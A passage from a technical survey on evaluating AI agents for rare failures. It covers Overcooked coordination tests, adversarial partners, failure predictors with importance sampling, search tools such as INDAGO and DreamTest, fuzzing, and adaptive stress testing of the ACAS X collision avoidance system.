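Training with a mixture of ten cloned and ten planning partners had the opposite effect. Compared with training on 20 clones, it raised average reward considerably but left the test scores about the same. The reward probably rose because it was measured with the same half-and-half mixture of partners. The gain came entirely from one layout, Bottleneck, where the chefs have to take turns in a narrow corridor.

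Average reward is still a reasonable guide to general ability, because some changes to training affected reward and test scores in the same way. Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both. Using a larger group of planning partners usually made no difference or lowered both, perhaps because those partners varied too much for the agent to learn to work with them all.

The experiment is good evidence that the tests measure something average reward does not, but weaker evidence that they predict how well an agent will work with people, because the comparison used only simulated partners. Some effects also depended on the kitchen layout. In Center Pots, for example, starting from varied positions lowered the partner-test scores of agents trained with a planning partner.

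Knott and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust, because the tests cannot cover every situation. They also note that each of their agents trained on only one layout, and they call for more varied kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, almost all of which leave the kitchen unchanged. The five methods they trained on single layouts failed when tested on 100 new ones. Their own agent, trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, did better on those layouts and also scored highest with 73 human players in two kitchens it had never trained in.

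### Four odd partners, scored separately

A tester can also use unusual partners without specifying the right response to each. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, paired agents with four scripted chefs and recorded each team's reward. The agents in the table differ in the partners they trained with. The self-play agent's partners had learned by playing with copies of themselves. CoMeDi trains partners to have incompatible habits, and PopGen uses a language model to invent and program partners. The rewards include points for intermediate tasks, so they can't be compared with Knott and colleagues' scores.

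| What the partner does | Self-play | CoMeDi | PopGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads onions | 12 | 11 | 36 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 0 | 141 | 53 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot, but never serves | 242 | 81 | 341 |
| Waits for the soup to cook, then serves | 0 | 112 | 53 |
| Average | 63 | 86 | 121 |

The self-play agent's average of 63 comes almost entirely from one partner. The agent had rarely needed to handle onions in training because its partners mostly did so. It loaded no onions with any of the four test partners, so nobody cooked when it was paired with the two that only serve.

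PopGen's agent had the best average, but CoMeDi's earned more than twice as much with both partners that only serve. Without that comparison, a tester could have blamed the score of 53 on the partner. PopGen's results also varied widely between training runs. Its reward with its worst-scoring partner averaged 31 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 45. Teiletche and colleagues used only scripted partners and say a study with people is still necessary.

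### When more than one response is sensible

A hand-written test needs one clearly right answer. If the partner is already holding a dish and a pot needs onions, the agent should fetch an onion. But if the partner's hands are empty, fetching either an onion or a dish could be right, depending on how the partner likes to play. Knott and colleagues discarded such ambiguous situations, which they found to be relatively rare. They suggest that as agents improve, testers could bring these situations back and accept any of several reasonable responses, but someone would still have to decide which responses count as reasonable.

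In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) count how often the two chefs help each other instead of judging single moves. They count an exchange when one chef's action makes the other's possible, as when one puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. An exchange is constructive if the onion ends up in a served soup and the chefs have not just passed it back and forth. In a kitchen where neither chef can reach everything, human-agent teams that exchanged more also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was only 0.19 in a kitchen where either chef could make soup alone.

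In that second kitchen, Biswas and colleagues also paired four agents with a scripted chef who kept leaving onions on the counter for them. The agents failed to act on 76 to 100 percent of these offers. With human partners, they failed to act on 70 to 98 percent.

An agent that ignores an offered onion may do just as well by fetching its own. But two of the four agents ignored every offer from the scripted chef and earned nothing, so ignoring the offers was clearly a mistake for them. The other two mostly worked alone and earned 36 and 43 points. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent is for. Biswas and colleagues regard working mostly alone as a failing, partly because people lose trust in a teammate who does not respond to them.

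Testers can also construct situations that have only one right answer. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that must gather facts from several colleagues to make a decision. A program first checks that the full set of facts leads to a single answer. The experimenters then make one colleague unreliable, for example by having it report a security clearance for April when the agent needs the one for March. The right answer stays the same, and the agent can still reach it by asking again. With reliable colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.7 percent of tasks correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered 96.7 percent. When a colleague answered about the wrong thing, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 45.8 percent and Claude Opus 5's fell to 90.7 percent.

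### Partners that make any agent fail

Hand-written tests only cover situations that somebody has thought of. A program that searches for difficult partners could find others, but Knott and colleagues explain that this is hard in a cooperative game. If the program has full control of the partner, it can block the serving point so that no soup is delivered and every agent scores zero, however good it is.

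The problem is to limit the adversary without ruling out the partners worth testing. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require it to be a sensible partner for somebody. Formally, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\pi \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \quad \text{for some } \pi',$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of policies that earn the most reward alongside $\pi'$. They used this approach to attack an agent that earned 240 points with a copy of itself. The search found a partner with which it earned only 4.6. The agent expected both chefs to move around the kitchen clockwise, and this partner went counterclockwise. That is a real weakness, because going counterclockwise works perfectly well with a chef who does the same.

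The formal condition can still allow sabotage. If $\pi'$ blocks the serving point, every reply earns zero reward, so every reply, including sabotage, counts as a best reply. In Lauffer and colleagues' training method, the adversary learns by earning reward with a helper agent, and it did not use sabotage in their experiments.

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, restrict the adversary to partners produced by a model of cooperative play, which the adversary cannot alter. Even then, a search for the lowest reward settled on unhelpful partners, including one that stood still in a corner. They therefore search for high regret, which they define as

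$$\text{regret} = V(\pi_P, \pi_P) - V(\pi_P, \pi_C),$$

where $V$ is the expected return of a pair, $\pi_P$ is the partner and $\pi_C$ is the agent. Regret is high when the partner does well with a copy of itself but badly with the agent. In a trial with 40 people, an agent trained against such partners earned 38 percent more than the previous best method in the harder of two kitchens. In the other, the difference was not significant.

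Regret excludes saboteurs, but it also excludes some partners that a tester should care about. Two copies of a chef who stands still make no soup, so that chef's regret can never be above zero, and a search for high-regret partners would pass over it. But people sometimes leave the keyboard mid-game, and in many kitchens a good agent could keep cooking alone. Knott and colleagues' hand-written test of a motionless partner covers that case.

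## Simulated drivers and humanoids and the search for their failures

A program that searches for hard Overcooked partners has to exclude saboteurs. The search is simpler for an agent that acts alone, because its developers usually have a generator of valid configurations, such as random roads, and can search those for failures. Uesato and colleagues built such a search in 2018 for two simulated agents that rarely failed.

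One agent drove a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. Twelve numbers set the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The other agent controlled a humanoid that had to stay standing from a given starting pose. It failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres. This was the humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained on slightly fewer than 300,000 episodes, and even a test of that many random episodes would have had about a 7 percent chance of finding no fall.

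### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A failure predictor is a cheap model that estimates

$$f_*(x) = P(F(x, Z) = 1),$$

the probability that the agent fails in configuration $x$. If a tester knew $f_*$ exactly, the fastest way to see a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly in the configuration where $f_*$ is highest.

A predictor needs examples of failure to learn from, and collecting 100 falls from the finished humanoid would take about 11 million episodes. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from training instead, when weaker versions of the same agent failed far more often. Their procedure has five steps:

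1. During training, record each episode's configuration and outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions in order to explore.
2. Discard the early episodes, in which the agent fails very often. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 episodes for the driver and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
3. Train a neural network to predict the outcome from the other recorded quantities.
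4. Draw a large pool of configurations from the operating distribution (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses) and score them all with the network, which costs very little compared with running the agent.
5. Run the finished agent in the highest-scoring configuration. If it passes, return to step 4 with a new pool.

Drawing a new pool each time adds variety, which helps if the network is wrong about the configuration it scores highest.

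The predictor can be useful even if it badly misjudges how often the finished agent fails. Suppose the failure probability is a product $g(x)h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends on the difficulty of the configuration and $h$ on the weakness of version $\theta$ of the agent. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides examples of failure for learning $g$ 1,000 times as fast. An error in $h$ multiplies every configuration's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking.

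The table gives the expected number of episodes until the first failure, as the median over five trained agents with the range in brackets.

| Method | Driver | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Replaying training failures | found none | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

The predictor cut the expected search time for the humanoid from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. Pools ten times as large lowered the medians further, to 3 episodes for the driver and 11 for the humanoid.

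Replaying training failures is the simplest alternative because it needs no predictor, but it is unreliable. One humanoid agent had learned to cope with every pose that had made it fall in training but still fell from others. A tester who replayed only the old failures would have seen no falls.

### Turning found failures into a failure rate

A search that finds a fall in 33 episodes proves that the humanoid can fall, but not how often it would, because the search tests hard poses far more often than they occur. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each test. If $p_X(x)$ is the probability of configuration $x$ in the operating distribution and $q(x)$ is the probability that the tester picks it, the estimated failure rate after $n$ tests is

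$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_X(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 roads is dangerous. A car crashes on half of its drives on dangerous roads and never crashes elsewhere, so its true failure rate is $0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005$. A tester runs 1,000 episodes, half of them on dangerous roads, and sees about 250 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, because the tester picked dangerous roads 500 times as often as they occur. The estimated failure rate is $250 \times 0.002/1000 = 0.0005$, which matches the true rate.

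A random sample of 1,000 roads would include about one of the dangerous type and would have a 61 percent chance of producing no crashes. Random testing would need about 670,000 episodes to match the precision of the weighted test.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true failure rate. The tester's choice of $q$ cancels out:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x) = \sum_x p_X(x)\,f_*(x) = p.$$

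This holds however poor the predictor is, provided that every configuration in which the agent can fail has some chance of being picked. But an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in a single test. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 1,000 drives on ordinary roads, which nobody suspected. Its true failure rate is then about 0.0015, three times the earlier figure of 0.0005. Only 500 of the tester's episodes use ordinary roads, so there is a 61 percent chance that none of them ends in a crash and the tester still reports about 0.0005. A single crash in those episodes would have a weight of about 2 and add 0.002 to the estimate.

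Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate is most precise when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$. If two poses are equally common and one causes falls four times as often, the tester should use that pose twice as often as the other. In practice, they draw configurations from the operating distribution, keep each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f$ is the predictor's estimate, and discard the rest without running them.

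To estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three, with 95 percent reliability, the researchers needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For the driver, they needed 750, compared with 11,000. These reductions are large, but much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate rate requires testing every kind of configuration in which the agent fails. By the rule of three, 15,000 random episodes without a fall would only have shown that the humanoid fell less than once in 5,000 episodes.

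A developer can also use the estimates to choose which version of an agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor quickly identified the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable. The last version was not the safest, because reliability rose and fell during training, whereas average return usually keeps rising. A developer who releases the last version because it has the best return may therefore pass over a safer one.

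All these results depend on the final agent failing in ways related to its predecessors' failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the agent's failures look nothing like its predecessors'. The search then tests configurations the agent has mastered, and the estimated failure rate is likely to be too low, as with the unsuspected crashes on ordinary roads. For the humanoid, they used a network that gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in the training record. They also suggest running random tests alongside the search and relying on those if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against new kinds of failure only if they are common enough for random testing to find.

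### Altering configurations to make failure more likely

Picking configurations from a random pool can find only those already in it. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, built a tool called INDAGO that alters configurations to raise the agent's predicted chance of failure. They tested it on three agents: one that parks a car among other vehicles, one that controls a walking humanoid, and one that drives along a track using camera images.

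INDAGO can search by hill climbing or with a genetic algorithm. Hill climbing starts from one configuration, often one in which the agent failed during training. It makes a set of altered copies, keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats the process from there until time runs out. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of configurations, combines parts of the best ones, and alters the results.

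INDAGO can choose which settings to alter by computing the gradient of the prediction, which measures how strongly each setting affects the prediction. In the parking task, for example, if the gradient is largest for the direction the car initially faces, the search turns the car. The agent runs only in the final configuration from each search. The table gives the average number of failures in 100 of these configurations when INDAGO uses gradients and starts its searches from training failures.

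| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random pool | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The predictor behind these results was poor. In the parking task, only 24 percent of the configurations it flagged were failures, and it missed 83 percent of the actual failures. It was still good enough to guide a search, because each promising configuration counted as a failure only if the agent then failed on it in the simulator.

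Finding a failure is useful only if the task was possible. To check this, Biagiola and Tonella resumed training the agents on the configurations they had failed. Each agent learned to pass them, so the failures came from weaknesses in the agents, not from impossible tests.

### Forty-two crashes of much the same kind

The genetic search found almost four times as many driving failures as hill climbing, but Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing. They grouped the failed episodes into clusters by the path the car took, or by the humanoid's height over time. If $\eta_i$ is the share of a method's failures in cluster $i$ and there are $k$ clusters, its diversity is the normalised entropy

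$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\log_2\eta_i.$$

This score is 0 if all the failures are in one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly across clusters. With two clusters, for instance, a split of 41 to 1 gives 0.16. The genetic search found 42 driving failures but scored only 0.13, while hill climbing found 11 and scored 0.87, so a developer would learn more about what is wrong with the driver from hill climbing's failures.

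Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, made variety a second goal of the search. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, scores each configuration on its predicted chance of failure and its distance from configurations already chosen, then looks for candidates that no other candidate beats on both. Its best variants found 83 percent more distinct failures (separate clusters of paths) than INDAGO's genetic search on driving and 40 percent more on parking. The genetic search is a fairly weak baseline on this measure because its driving failures were so similar to one another. INDAGO-Nexus also measures distance between configurations before running them, so it can choose two quite different roads that lead to the same crash.

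### Near misses as a guide

Biagiola and Tonella also tested what happens when training failures are a poor guide to the final agent. They trained new agents in easier settings, with no parked cars, gentler curves and less varied starting poses, until replaying failures from training was almost useless. Replay found an average of 1 failure in the parking task, 1 for the humanoid and 2 in driving, while INDAGO's hill climbing, starting from random configurations, still found 3 in each.

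The search did better still with a predictor of near misses, which estimated how close the humanoid came to falling and how far the car strayed from the centre of the road. It then found 12 humanoid failures and 10 driving failures. In parking, where the measure was the length of the episode, it still found only 3. A long episode may mean only that the car started far from its space, so length was a weak indicator of danger.

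Near misses can therefore help when failures in the training record are scarce or out of date, but someone has to choose a sensible way to measure how close an agent came to failing. The experiment does not test the worst case for Uesato and colleagues' assumption, in which the final agent fails in a way that no earlier version came close to.

### When every success scores the same

An outside tester who has the finished agent but no training record can use fuzzing, in which a program runs the software on many slightly altered inputs and keeps altering the promising ones. Fuzzers for reinforcement-learning agents, such as MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, treat a low return as a sign that failure may be near.

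Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that this sign is weak for well-trained agents, whose returns are almost always high. In the game Cart Pole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for 500 steps. Every success has a return of exactly 500, even one that nearly failed, so the return cannot guide the search toward failures. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, returns vary, but some safe starting conditions have low returns, which can draw the search away from the real failures.

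Prior Random Testing does not use reward. For each setting, the tester names the value that should make the task hardest. In Cart Pole, these values are the extremes of the cart's position and speed and of the pole's angle and rotation. The method tests at or near those values first, then places further tests in the largest remaining gaps.

Suppose a single setting ranges from 0 to 1, its hardest values are the two ends, and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap is 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest tested values, but 1 is 0.3 from the nearest tested value. The next test is therefore at or close to 1, and the one after that is near 0.5. With several settings, the method first chooses a value for the setting with the widest gap. It then chooses values for the others by comparing only with earlier tests that had a similar value for that first setting.

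Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 runs. The quality-diversity search in the table looks for failures and varied behaviour at the same time.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
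| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

On Cart Pole, both fuzzers took more than four times as many tests as random testing. But on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, MDPFuzz found the failures quickly because they lay inside a region of low returns and it could follow the returns to them. Prior Random Testing was slower because Lin and colleagues had slightly misjudged where the hardest case was. They had chosen a standing start near the bottom of the valley, but the failures were some way to the right of it.

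The fuzzers' counts evidently leave out the 2,000 passing tests that Lin and colleagues started them with, which weakens MDPFuzz's win on Mountain Car. On the humanoid, Prior Random Testing's advantage over CureFuzz and the quality-diversity search was not statistically significant.

Many failures formed solid blocks in the hard regions, and these blocks appeared in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms. A tester can therefore reuse a good guess about where one agent fails when testing another. Other failures were isolated points surrounded by successes. Only the even spread of tests could find these isolated failures, and it was slow to do so. The quality-diversity search, which keeps testing around any failure it finds, missed one whole group of Cart Pole failures.

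Prior Random Testing does not give a failure rate, because it favours hard configurations without correcting for how often they occur in use. A failure with every setting at its extreme may also matter little if the agent almost never starts in that configuration.

### Outdated labels and replayed failures

In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified two flaws in how earlier studies had evaluated the searches that learn from training records.

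One flaw is that a training record shows whether the agent failed at that point in its training, whereas the audit is about the finished agent. Earlier studies had nevertheless scored predictors against the recorded outcomes. Xu and colleagues reran the recorded configurations with the finished agents. The outcome changed in 2.0 percent of parking configurations, 7.9 percent of humanoid ones and 10.0 percent of driving ones. Because failures are rare, even small shares like these matter. In the parking task, 71 recorded failures became passes, more than half of the total, and the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 percent. A predictor that matched the old record perfectly would have flagged many configurations that the agent could now handle.

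Not all the changes come from learning. For the humanoid, 439 failures became passes, but 406 passes became failures. The humanoid and driving simulators are partly random, so the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so chance affects their new labels too. Biagiola and Tonella reduced this problem when they tested INDAGO's configurations on these two tasks by running each one ten times and counting a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs.

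The other flaw is that earlier studies counted repeated failures as discoveries. A search that starts from known failures can return its own starting point or another failure already in the record. Xu and colleagues count a failure as new only if its configuration differs from every recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. In one driving experiment, a genetic search found an average of 36.8 failures per run, of which 33.0 were exact replays. INDAGO's genetic search also started from recorded failures, so its 42 driving failures may include replays too.

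### Imagined episodes

Xu and colleagues' own method, DreamTest, replaces the usual predictor with a world model. This is a neural network that learns from the step-by-step training record how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. For a new configuration, it generates several possible episodes without running the agent or the simulator. At each imagined step $t$, it outputs a probability $\hat d_t$ that the episode ends there and a score $\hat y_t$ for how likely that ending is to be a failure. The score for one imagined episode is

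$$s = \sum_t \hat y_t\,\hat d_t \prod_{u<t}(1-\hat d_u),$$

where the product is the probability that the episode has lasted until step $t$. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the episode ends at the first step, with a failure score of 0.9, and that otherwise it ends at the second, with a score of 0.1. Then $s = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. DreamTest averages $s$ over the imagined episodes and uses the result only to rank configurations, since it is not a reliable probability.

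To check whether imagining the episode helps, Xu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the same network's internal description of each configuration. They scored both methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. On driving, the score was 0.393 with imagined episodes and 0.177 without. On the humanoid, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.210 and 0.205. Imagining the episode probably helps less there because the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid falls, while a crash depends on what the car does along the road.

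Each method then proposed 50 configurations, and Xu and colleagues counted the new failures. They paired each predictor with several kinds of search, and the table compares the best DreamTest pairing with the best rival.

| Task | DreamTest | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29 percent |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22 percent |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79 percent |

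The humanoid difference was not statistically significant. All the figures in the table come from averaging the predictions of ten trained models. With a single model, DreamTest still had the highest average on each task, but its lead on driving was smaller (7.7 against 6.3). Random testing and MDPFuzz found fewer than one new failure on parking and driving, and at most four on the humanoid.

DreamTest's best results on the humanoid and in driving came from scoring a random pool of configurations and testing the top-ranked ones, much as Uesato and colleagues had done in 2018. In driving, the more elaborate searches used too many of their 50 tests on replays. Ranking a pool found 12.2 new failures in almost five clusters of behaviour, while the genetic search with DreamTest found only 3.8, nearly all in one cluster. Xu and colleagues suggest that an accurate predictor can keep a genetic search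 close to a known failure, where small changes produce the same crash again.

That also shows the limit of their rule for new failures. A road that differs from a recorded one only in the fourth decimal place counts as new, even if the car leaves it at the same bend. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the methods using from 2 to 40 clusters, and DreamTest covered the most clusters in most comparisons. But they acknowledge that clusters are only a stand-in for separate causes. Someone still has to look at the crashes to tell whether two have the same cause.

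None of these later studies tested an agent as reliable as Uesato and colleagues' humanoid. Random testing found about one failure in 100 configurations in Biagiola and Tonella's tasks, and at least one in 2,000 in Lin and colleagues'. Nobody has yet shown that the newer methods keep their advantage when failures are as rare as one in 110,000. They may, but a training record would contain fewer useful examples at that rate.

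### Chance events after the start

Every search described so far chooses a starting configuration and does not intervene during the episode. If a failure depends on an unlucky event halfway through, such as another car braking at the wrong moment, a tester may have to run even a well-chosen configuration many times before that event occurs. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier methods for this limitation and applied importance sampling at every step, making dangerous events more likely and multiplying the corresponding weights together. If their method makes one event ten times as likely as normal and a later one five times as likely, an episode containing both gets a weight of $1/50$.

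They tried it in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal while a patch of lava moves around. The agent failed in about 4 of every 1,000 episodes. Their method settled on that rate after an average of 552 episodes, while random testing took 19,306. Its episodes were longer, so the reduction in simulated steps was proportionally smaller, from 78,300 to 8,884. A tester using the method must be able to control the simulator's chance events and know how likely each one would normally be.

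## Aircraft collision avoidance and the most likely path to failure

Two aircraft on converging courses may pass safely or nearly collide, depending on what their pilots do in the last minute. Adaptive stress testing controls those actions and searches for the most probable sequence that ends in a near collision. Researchers developed it while testing ACAS X, an onboard system that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft.

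### Advice computed from a model

Large airliners and cargo aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system. The older system, TCAS, entered service in 1993. It tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace it. Both systems take the same inputs and give the same kinds of advice, but choose it differently.

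The developers of ACAS X wrote a probabilistic model of how encounters between aircraft unfold, with penalties for collisions and for needless alerts. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) explains that a computer then solved the model by dynamic programming. This technique starts at the end of an encounter, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. To find the best advice with ten seconds left, it uses the penalties it has already calculated for nine seconds left. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes the stored result as a large lookup table.

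ACAS X does not learn by trial and error, but like a trained agent's policy, it optimises an expected total, and a good average can hide its rare failures. The testers treated it as a black box, so their method would work equally well on a neural network. NASA's *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training agents by trial and error for a related task, keeping drones apart.

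The main safety measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) compares ACAS X with TCAS on several sets of simulated encounters. ACAS X had 17 to 54 percent fewer near collisions, depending on the set, and on another set it gave 52 percent fewer alerts. In almost six million encounters based on radar records, the near-collision rate was 2.18 per 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 with ACAS X. These encounters start from dangerous positions, so the figures are not rates per flight.

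The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and others are for specialised missions (Xo), uncrewed aircraft (Xu) and small drones (sXu). *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on another version, which NASA tested with crewed rotorcraft in a series completed in 2023. *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft* (Sampson, 2026) describes FAA-contracted flights of an ACAS X-based system for large uncrewed aircraft.

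### An opponent in place of chance

No collision avoidance system can prevent every near collision. Pilots take time to respond, sensors are noisy, and a system that warned of every remote danger would give too many alerts. If a search may do anything it likes with the other aircraft, it can nearly always cause a collision, much as an unrestricted Overcooked partner can always block the serving point. Adaptive stress testing limits its opponent by making unlikely events expensive. It works as follows:

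1. Draw the aircraft's starting positions, speeds and headings, and keep them fixed throughout the search.
2. At each second, let a searching agent choose the disturbance that the simulator would normally draw at random. For ACAS X, the disturbances were the pilots' own changes of speed, climb and turn.
3. Advance the simulator by one second. If ACAS X gives advice, the pilots follow its vertical instructions after five seconds, or after three if it changes earlier advice.
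4. Reward the searching agent, and repeat until the encounter ends.
5. Run thousands of encounters from the same start and return the sequence with the highest total reward.

Lee and colleagues define the reward as

$$R(s,z)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near collision,}\\-d & \text{if it ends without one,}\\\log p(z\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the disturbance, $p(z\mid s)$ is its likelihood in state $s$, $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The bonus must be large enough that an improbable near collision still scores better than a probable miss.

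Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the third line gives the highest score to the most probable route to a near collision. Suppose one route needs three events with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs two events with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.0001. The first route has a total probability of 0.001 and scores $-6.9$ before the bonus. The second has a total probability of 0.000081 and scores $-9.4$. The search returns the first, even though it requires three unlikely events instead of one.

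Lee and colleagues added the miss distance later. At first, they gave every encounter without a near collision a reward of minus infinity. A miss by 600 feet therefore received the same reward as a miss by two miles, and the search was little better than random testing until it found a near collision.

### Searching a sealed program

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with an internal memory. The testers could start the program and run it forward, but they couldn't inspect that memory or save it partway through an encounter. This made it harder to use a search that goes back to a promising moment and tries something else.

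Lee and colleagues solved the problem with random seeds. The searching agent picks a seed for each second, and the same seed always produces the same disturbance from the same situation. To return to the twentieth second of an encounter, the search restarts the simulator and replays the first twenty seeds. The simulator only has to output the likelihood of each step, whether a near collision has occurred, and the miss distance.

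The search itself is a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Its tree records the seed sequences tried so far. Each simulated encounter follows existing branches for a while, adds a new one, and continues with random seeds to the end. The algorithm then updates the average reward of every branch it followed. When it chooses among existing branches, it takes the seed $u$ with the highest value of

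$$Q(h,u)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,u)}},$$

where $h$ is the sequence of seeds so far, $Q(h,u)$ is the average reward from that point on after choosing $u$, $N(h)$ is the number of visits to $h$, and $N(h,u)$ is the number of times $u$ followed. The first term favours seeds that have worked well, and the second favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the balance.

There are far too many seeds to try them all, and if the algorithm picked a new one on every visit, it would never return to a good branch. It therefore adds a seed only while the number already tried at $h$ is below $kN(h)^\alpha$. With Lee and colleagues' settings of $k=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.85$, this limit allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and 177 after 1,000.

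The disadvantage of seeds is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't improve a good turn by making it slightly sharper. It can only draw another turn and test whether it is better.

### Near collisions in the prototypes

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, running 2,000 simulations of each, and found near collisions in 18. They took the starting positions from a statistical model of US air traffic built from radar data. Random simulation found none in the same encounters with the same computing time, up to about 40 minutes per encounter. In the other 82 encounters, either no near collision was possible from the starting positions or the search missed it, and the results don't show which.

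Many of the near collisions came from bad timing. In one, ACAS X issued an advisory to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. The pilot then began climbing towards the other aircraft, which was now above. ACAS X reversed the advisory, but the pilot needed another three seconds to respond, and the two aircraft came too close. Sharp turns made such cases worse by shortening the time available.

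Other near collisions occurred only when pilots behaved more strangely. Some initially manoeuvred sharply against the advice, and others flew level until they were about to pass another aircraft, then accelerated vertically towards it. ACAS X could guard against the second case by intervening earlier, but it would then give more alerts in encounters that would have ended safely. Lee and colleagues consider these manoeuvres extremely rare and leave that trade-off to the designers.

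Simulating a separate set of 100 three-aircraft encounters 1,000 times each produced near collisions in 25 of them. Some exposed a fault in coordination. Aircraft using ACAS X exchange messages in pairs to settle which should climb and which should descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they go around it. In those encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the system directed them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation.

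The ACAS X team already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this, and the developers of both systems were working on it. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the team, and the results contributed to the certification case. Lee and colleagues do not say that the searches led to any particular change in the system. The clearest benefit was a set of concrete examples that developers could replay and examine.

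The FAA also used other kinds of evidence. Mathematical proofs can rule out a failure, which a search cannot, but researchers had to limit them to core parts of ACAS X and use simpler models of aircraft and pilots. Large random simulations estimate how often failures occur. The stress test ran the actual program and showed how some of the remaining failures happen.

### Encounters that only one system survives

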